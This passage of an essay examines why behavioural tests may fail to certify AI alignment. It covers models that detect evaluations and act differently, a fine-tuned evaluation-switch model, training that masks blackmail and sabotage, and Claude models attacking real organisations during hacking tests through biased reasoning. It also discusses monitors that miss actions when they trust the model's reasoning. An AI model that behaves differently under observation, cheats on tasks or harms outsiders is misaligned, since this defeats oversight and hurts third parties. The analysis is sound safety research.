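The same paper has a more encouraging result about agents that can't tell testing from use. Let R be which of the two the agent is in, with equal chances, and let Z be everything it can observe. Their mutual information, I(Z; R), is zero if Z reveals nothing about R, and about 0.69 if Z gives it away completely. Let V be the largest possible difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. Then

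V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)).

If the situations in testing and use look identical to the agent, V is zero and the test results carry over in full, as they do for a CoinRun agent that gets its levels from the same program in both settings. But the bound loosens quickly once the agent has clues that distinguish the two. To guarantee that the failure rate in use is within 0.1 percentage points of the rate in testing, this formula requires a mutual information of no more than 0.0000005. A language model that can read a test's instructions will often have far more information than that.

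### The demonstration with a language model

Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to give one harmless label when a message announced an evaluation and another when a message announced real use. On new prompts with the same announcements, the model chose the right label every time. This demonstration responds to the possible objection that training tends to produce simple policies, and so would seldom produce one that behaves differently under test.

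This shows that a real language model can have such a policy and that about 1,500 examples are enough to teach it. It answers the objection less well, because the examples taught the switch directly, which leaves open whether training produces such switches when nobody intends it to. An evaluator could also have found this switch without looking inside the model, by trying both announcements.

The switch depended on exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two-thirds of the cases it gave no valid label. Otherwise it almost always gave the evaluation label, even when the message meant that the model was in real use. So the low figure mostly reflects the model failing to do the task, rather than switching to its other policy.

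Santos-Grueiro considers behavioral tests valid measures of performance within H_E, but thinks it is a mistake to extend their results to how the model behaves everywhere. The paper does not claim that benchmarks are badly designed or that good behavior is a sign of deception. It recommends looking at internal activity as well, but does not claim that current methods for doing so can guarantee anything.

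### Models that recognize a test

The bounds assume that a test situation is like the corresponding situation in use. A model that detects tests breaks this assumption even if the developer copies every other detail, because the model's classification of the situation as a test is itself part of the situation. If the model classifies every trial as a likely test but hardly ever does so in use, most situations in use never occurred in testing, so no w exists.

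AI models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

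A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic reported a narrower figure for the same model, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share for three other recent Claude models was 32% to 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader of the audit can't correct for the effect.

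The direction does vary. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated on. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated how often it cheated on that task without the line almost fivefold.

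Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for had a significant effect on its performance, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. The models that most often misstated the test's purpose had the largest gaps. No standard correction will therefore turn a test score into a rate for real use.

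A developer can still measure the effect for a given model by running the same trials with and without the clues, and can report both rates. Tests taken from real conversations also help. Williams and colleagues found that models given such tests classified the conversation as an evaluation about as often as models in actual use did, and far less often than in traditional tests.

Bad behavior in a test is informative even if the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said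 an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. A clean record deserves less weight than a bad one when the model suspects it is being tested.

### Training on cases like the test

A test can also lose its value even if the model doesn't recognize it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They generated many similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. The rate of misaligned behavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% with transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values, and to about 1% with a larger set of these.

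Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on dilemmas of this kind. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

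The 1% is a real result about dilemmas like those in the test. But training had made such dilemmas familiar to the model, so its score was no longer strong evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

Other training data did carry over. One set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on this set matched the best result on the test with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the separate audit. A reader can therefore interpret a test score only if the developer discloses whether the training included cases like those in the test.

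### How much weight behavioral evidence can bear

Laws and guidelines increasingly ask developers for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 of these laws and guidelines and argue that behavioral tests can't provide this evidence. They call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

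They object only to claims of absence. They accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that a model has some capability or to put limits on its bias. But a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had that objective.

Defenders of behavioral evidence reply that regulators already rely on probabilities. Nobody proves that an aircraft can't crash, and a well-argued safety case based on good tests can support a decision about an AI model in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products operate in. Language models have no comparable limits yet. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are some of the best evidence for the defenders, because the researchers checked them against real use. But the forecasts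 concern the rates of known kinds of misbehavior, so they don't show that a model lacks a hidden objective.

"Insufficient" evidence can still be useful. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the tests would expose one 80% of the time. If the model passes and there are no false alarms, the probability falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. But if the model would recognize the tests and hide the objective, they would almost never expose it, and the probability would stay at about 10%. The disagreement is therefore about how likely the tests are to expose a hidden objective, which the auditor can't learn from the clean record. That estimate has to come from other work, such as exercises in which one team plants an objective in a model and another team looks for it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one in which teams with access to the model's internal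 workings did considerably better than a team without it.

One proposal would add three kinds of internal evidence to the usual tests: a probe that detects the relevant internal state, an experiment that disables the components thought to produce the behavior, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent party would set minimum standards in advance, repeat the measurements and publish the outcome, including any failures. Probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full versions of that experiment on the largest models are not yet practical, nor are comparisons that require access to the model before safety training.

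Internal evidence can be fragile too, as they admit. An auditor who relied on the CoinRun agent's critic, for example, would have expected the agent to stop at the end wall. A behavioral test, moving the coin, first exposed the agent's proxy goal. For a small network that can't recognize tests, varied behavioral tests may be the best evidence available. The case for requiring internal evidence is much stronger when a model could infer what its evaluators want to see.

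People often test a model on its own and then use it in a larger product, which may add instructions, a memory, software tools and a filter. Tests of single replies from the bare model support claims only about single replies from that model. The developer needs to test the product as well, because the same addition may help one model and do nothing for another.

### A certificate for the CoinRun agent

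Suppose the developer froze the CoinRun agent, ran it on 3,000 new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and saw it collect every coin. The middle column below gives a certificate that these results would support. The right-hand column gives what someone would assert by signing only "this agent is aligned".

| Item | Certificate | "This agent is aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network in one saved file, identified by its checksum, with no further training | Any version that people still call "this agent" |
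| Distribution | New levels from the training program at its original settings, with the coin at the right-hand end beside the wall | Every situation |
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2027, while regular checks confirm that the levels still fit this description | No limit |
| Standard | The agent collects the coin before the attempt ends | Not stated, but suggests that the agent pursues its designers' goal |
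| Confidence | No failures in 3,000 independent trials, so a failure rate of at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence | Not stated, but suggests certainty |
| Exclusions | Levels with the coin elsewhere; changed graphics or rules; any claim about the agent's goal | None |

The checksum, a short code computed from the file, lets anyone confirm that the network in use is the one the developer tested. Any retraining ends the certificate's coverage, because good behavior with the old weights doesn't guarantee good behavior with the new ones. The certificate also covers only a set period, because the supply of levels may change even if the weights don't.

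The meaning of "aligned" determines how much of the unrestricted claim the data support. On the record reading, the 3,000 trials establish the claim without statistics, because the agent did nothing wrong in them. On the rate reading, they support the claim for the tested levels, with the stated bound and confidence.

They don't support it on the lifetime reading, even if no coin ever moves. A failure rate of up to 0.1% allows up to ten missed coins, on average, in the next 10,000 levels. If the developer began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the agent has a 3,001/6,001 chance, or about 50%, of also getting through its next 3,000 levels without a miss, and about a 10% chance of getting through its next 27,000.

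The possible-inputs reading requires the agent to do well in every situation in the chosen set. A random sample can easily miss a rare level on which the agent always fails, and it includes no levels of a kind the developer never tested. If the set includes levels with the coin away from its usual place, this part of the claim is false for the CoinRun agent, even though the certificate is still true.

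The trials don't support the suggestion about the agent's goal either, because an agent seeking the right-hand end would have done just as well in them. People who disagree about whether the agent was aligned in training can all sign the certificate, because it includes no claim about the goal.

A certificate should also distinguish situations the developer never tested from those in which the agent failed. Suppose the developer had already moved the coin and watched the agent run past it. "Levels with the coin elsewhere" would still be an accurate exclusion, but a buyer would probably take it to mean that nobody had tested them. The developer should report how many such levels the agent attempted and how many coins it missed.

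## Decide what a later failure does to the certificate

Suppose the certificate for the CoinRun agent is in force and someone reports a missed coin. That alone doesn't show that the certificate was wrong. It allowed for an occasional miss, at a rate of up to 0.1%. An investigator has to work out which of four findings, if any, fits the case:

- The certificate was *false*. On the day the developer signed it, the agent did not meet the stated standard under the stated conditions.
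- The certificate was *unsupported*. What it stated was true, but the developer's evidence did not establish it.
- The failure was *out of range*. The certificate was true and well supported, but it did not cover the situation in which the agent failed.
- The certificate had *lapsed*. It was true of the system the developer tested, but that system has since changed.

### A test for each finding

To check for a lapse, the investigator compares the checksum of the network in use with the one on the certificate. If they differ, the certificate no longer applies, but the change may not have caused the failure. The investigator can find out whether it did by running both networks on the level where the agent failed.

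To check whether the failure was out of range, the investigator compares the level where it happened with the certificate's description of the distribution. For CoinRun, the investigator only has to check where the coin is. This is harder if the developer wrote only "CoinRun levels", because no experiment on the agent can show what the developer meant. The investigator should probably read an ambiguous description in the buyer's favor, since the developer chose the words.

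To find out whether the certificate was false, someone has to run new trials with the saved network on levels of the certified kind. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of 30 or more failures in 10,000 levels is less than one in a million, so that result would show that the certificate was false. The levels that prompted the complaint don't count, since someone picked them because the network failed on them.

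To check whether the certificate was unsupported, the investigator ignores the failure and looks only at the evidence the developer had when signing. The certificate might be unsupported if, for example, the 3,000 trials were near copies of one another, or the developer tested 20 agents and reported only the best.

A certificate can be false even when the evidence for it is flawless, because a method that gives 95% confidence will occasionally be wrong. A careless developer may also issue a true certificate without enough evidence to support it. An investigator who wants to know whether the developer acted badly should therefore look at the evidence behind the certificate, whatever the new trials show.

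| Variant of the CoinRun case | What the tests show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests ordinary levels but certifies "every level of the game", and the coin later moves | The saved network misses about 41% of moved coins | False, and also unsupported |
| The developer certifies ordinary levels after testing 100 trivial variations of each of 30 levels | New ordinary levels confirm the 0.1% bound | Unsupported |
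| The developer certifies ordinary levels after 3,000 independent trials, and the coin later moves | New ordinary levels confirm the bound, but the failed level doesn't fit the description | Out of range |
| The developer retrains the agent for new graphics, and it starts to miss coins at the right-hand end | The old network collects those coins and the new one doesn't | Lapsed |
| The agent misses one coin in 5,000 ordinary levels | Same network, ordinary level, failure rate within the bound | None of the four |

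None of these findings depends on which goal the agent had. But if the certificate says only "this agent is aligned", the investigator must first choose between the verdicts. If they choose the indexed verdict, they must also find out which levels the statement referred to.

### What to do with the old work and the old agent

Suppose the agent that sorts insurance claims learned to approve any claim with a repair estimate attached, because in training the valid claims had estimates and the invalid ones didn't. It handled 200,000 claims in a year. Then people began to attach fake estimates, and it approved those claims too.

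The two goals differ on valid claims without an estimate and invalid claims with one. The retrospective verdict calls for searching the old files for such claims. So does the indexed verdict, because the reviewer could skip the search only if the files contained none, and would have to search them to find that out. Claims without an estimate are easy to find, but to look for invalid claims with one, the reviewer may have to check a random sample by hand. If 3,000 randomly chosen claims contain no wrong decision, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at most about 200 of the 200,000 decisions were wrong.

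The company should therefore treat the agent's past work in much the same way under either verdict, but the verdicts differ more about the agent's future. On the indexed verdict, the company may keep using the agent for the old kind of claim, as long as something reliably keeps the new kind away from it. On the retrospective verdict, the agent still has the wrong goal, so the company should retrain or replace it. The company could still reasonably use the agent for the old kind of claim for a while, since a known proxy that gives the right answers there is at least predictable.

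This difference disappears if nobody can screen out the new claims. A fake estimate looks like a real one, so the company would have to withdraw the agent on either verdict. It would also have to withdraw the agent if one failure could do irreversible harm and the screening is imperfect, or if the agent may have been behaving well only to avoid correction. Nobody can define a safe range for an agent of that last kind by the content of its claims.

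Retraining also produces a new network, which needs a new certificate and may have learned another proxy. If the developer trains it on cases like those the agent failed, good results on such cases prove little about how it will behave in other cases, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their fictional dilemmas.

### How European law dates a fault

Courts also have to decide when a product became defective. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The harm must be death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data, so a missed coin would not qualify.

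Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other circumstances. This test resembles the possible-inputs reading, with foreseeable use as the set of situations. A manufacturer can't shrink that set at will by listing exclusions. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

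Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This would be hard to prove for an agent with frozen weights, because it would have failed the same way in the same situation on the day of sale. The manufacturer would do better to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that situation, and that a tendency to fail in it was therefore not a defect.

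A manufacturer cannot use the timing defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a lack of necessary safety updates, and these are within its control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. Most companies that run their own models would therefore gain little by showing that a fault arose after the sale. The same goes for products that keep learning. Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of such learning, and under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm the product causes.

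Article 11 also gives manufacturers a defense if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was entering the market or under their control. Countries may restrict this defense. Where it exists, it would probably not help the manufacturer of an agent that learned a proxy like the CoinRun agent's, since researchers published that failure in 2022 and moving the coin exposes it. The case would be harder if the proxy depended on a fixed feature of the world that nobody had thought of varying.

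The EU AI Act comes closer to the indexed verdict. It assesses a high-risk system in light of its *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies, including the context and conditions. Providers must also manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they aren't completely free to choose the range. The high-risk category includes AI systems that set prices for life or health insurance but not game-playing agents.

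The Act also has a rule much like the one for a lapsed certificate. The provider must have a system assessed again after a *substantial modification*, which is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count. Such changes could alter its weights every day without ending its approval, whereas a certificate tied to a checksum would lapse at the first update.

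A change in the world alone is not a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. Organizations that use high-risk systems have other duties that partly cover such changes. If an organization controls the input data, it must keep that data relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

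The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses the Act lists, such as insurance pricing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It reasoned that whether an action is aligned depends on how the model understands its situation,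 and that most of the time the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise.

About six weeks later, Anthropic changed its verdict. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they said they believed.

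The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies rated 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then added signs that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. It wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reduced its use of the original route to zero, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

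One model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the single good outcome had been weak evidence of a good disposition.

The prompt's statement that there was no internet access was false from the start. Later tests suggest that a certificate that Mythos 5 would not seriously harm outsiders to complete a task would also have been false. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The certificate would also have been unsupported, because Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

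A narrower certificate, limited to the situations Anthropic had audited, could still be true, since it would not cover the incidents. A certificate for the product that customers use would not have covered them either, because the testers had switched off the product's safeguards against hacking. That is the closest any certificate here comes to lapsing, although nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with a related model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

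Vague assurances are harder to refute. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no "unknown propensities" that would increase alignment risk. These incidents might not have refuted a similar statement about Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. But most readers would have expected such a statement to rule out more.

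Anthropic found no single cause, but some of its evidence indicates that the problem arose in training. One version of Mythos 5 was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released another version, trained without those tasks, because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is the worst, a version with more training on such tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

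This supports the weak retrospective verdict that Mythos 5 would have behaved much the same way if the situation had come earlier. The case also partly resembles goal misgeneralization. Many of the training environments were simulations, and Anthropic suspects that its models learned to assume they were in one whenever they were unsure. But it also suspects that flawed training tasks rewarded cheating and so made some models more willing to cross boundaries. Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback, so the incident is at best a mixed case.

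Anthropic's response partly fit each verdict. The company rechecked old work by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and it found no other incident as severe. It also kept its models available for ordinary use, where it considers such behavior unlikely and the safeguards are on.

Outside observers disagreed about what was at fault. The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, responded to the July report by arguing that the important failure was alignment, because Claude should have realized it was in the real world and alerted Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one outside partner had built all the tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue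 again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring.

The supply-chain explanation is incomplete. AISI deliberately enabled internet access in its own July test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached outsiders, but not why it kept going when evidence suggested they were real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. By that standard, a mistaken belief reached through biased reasoning is a poor excuse.

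Newer models did better in Anthropic's recreation. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic's simulations can't easily settle this, because models in them can correctly conclude that they are in a simulation.

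### Noticing that a system has left its range

A monitor could catch some out-of-range situations before the agent fails in them. Let p again be the bound on the failure rate within the range, and q the share of situations outside it. If the monitor recognizes a share d of the outside situations and the agent then stops safely, the worst case becomes

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q)p + q(1 − d).

With p at 0.1%, q at 1% and d at 90%, the bound falls from about 1.1% to 0.2%. But if the monitor also stops the agent by mistake in 5% of ordinary situations, only about 15% of its alarms will be genuine, and the people who handle them may start to ignore them.

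The bigger difficulty is that d depends on what has changed. A detector may flag new graphics immediately and still miss a moved coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for when a CoinRun agent should hand control to a mentor, a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places.

Asking for help improved performance, but rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that reads it is unlikely to detect that the coin has moved. In the group's later work on CoinRun and a maze game, the sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple timer that had the agent ask for help if it hadn't solved a level after a while.

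The timer works because reaching the coin ends a CoinRun level, so a long attempt suggests that something has gone wrong. A timer wouldn't help detect a wrongly approved insurance claim, because a wrong approval takes no longer than a right one. The timer also goes off after the agent has passed the coin, which is acceptable only when a mentor can still go back for it.

The Claude incidents exposed a weakness in monitors that rely on a model's own account of its situation. One Anthropic monitor, which reads transcripts afterward, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. These check a condition of the test, so they don't depend on the model's account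 of its situation.

Developers can also ask the agent to stop when it is unsure. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harm. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But the instruction works only if the agent admits doubt. When Mythos 5 wrote that its actions might do real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the statement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.
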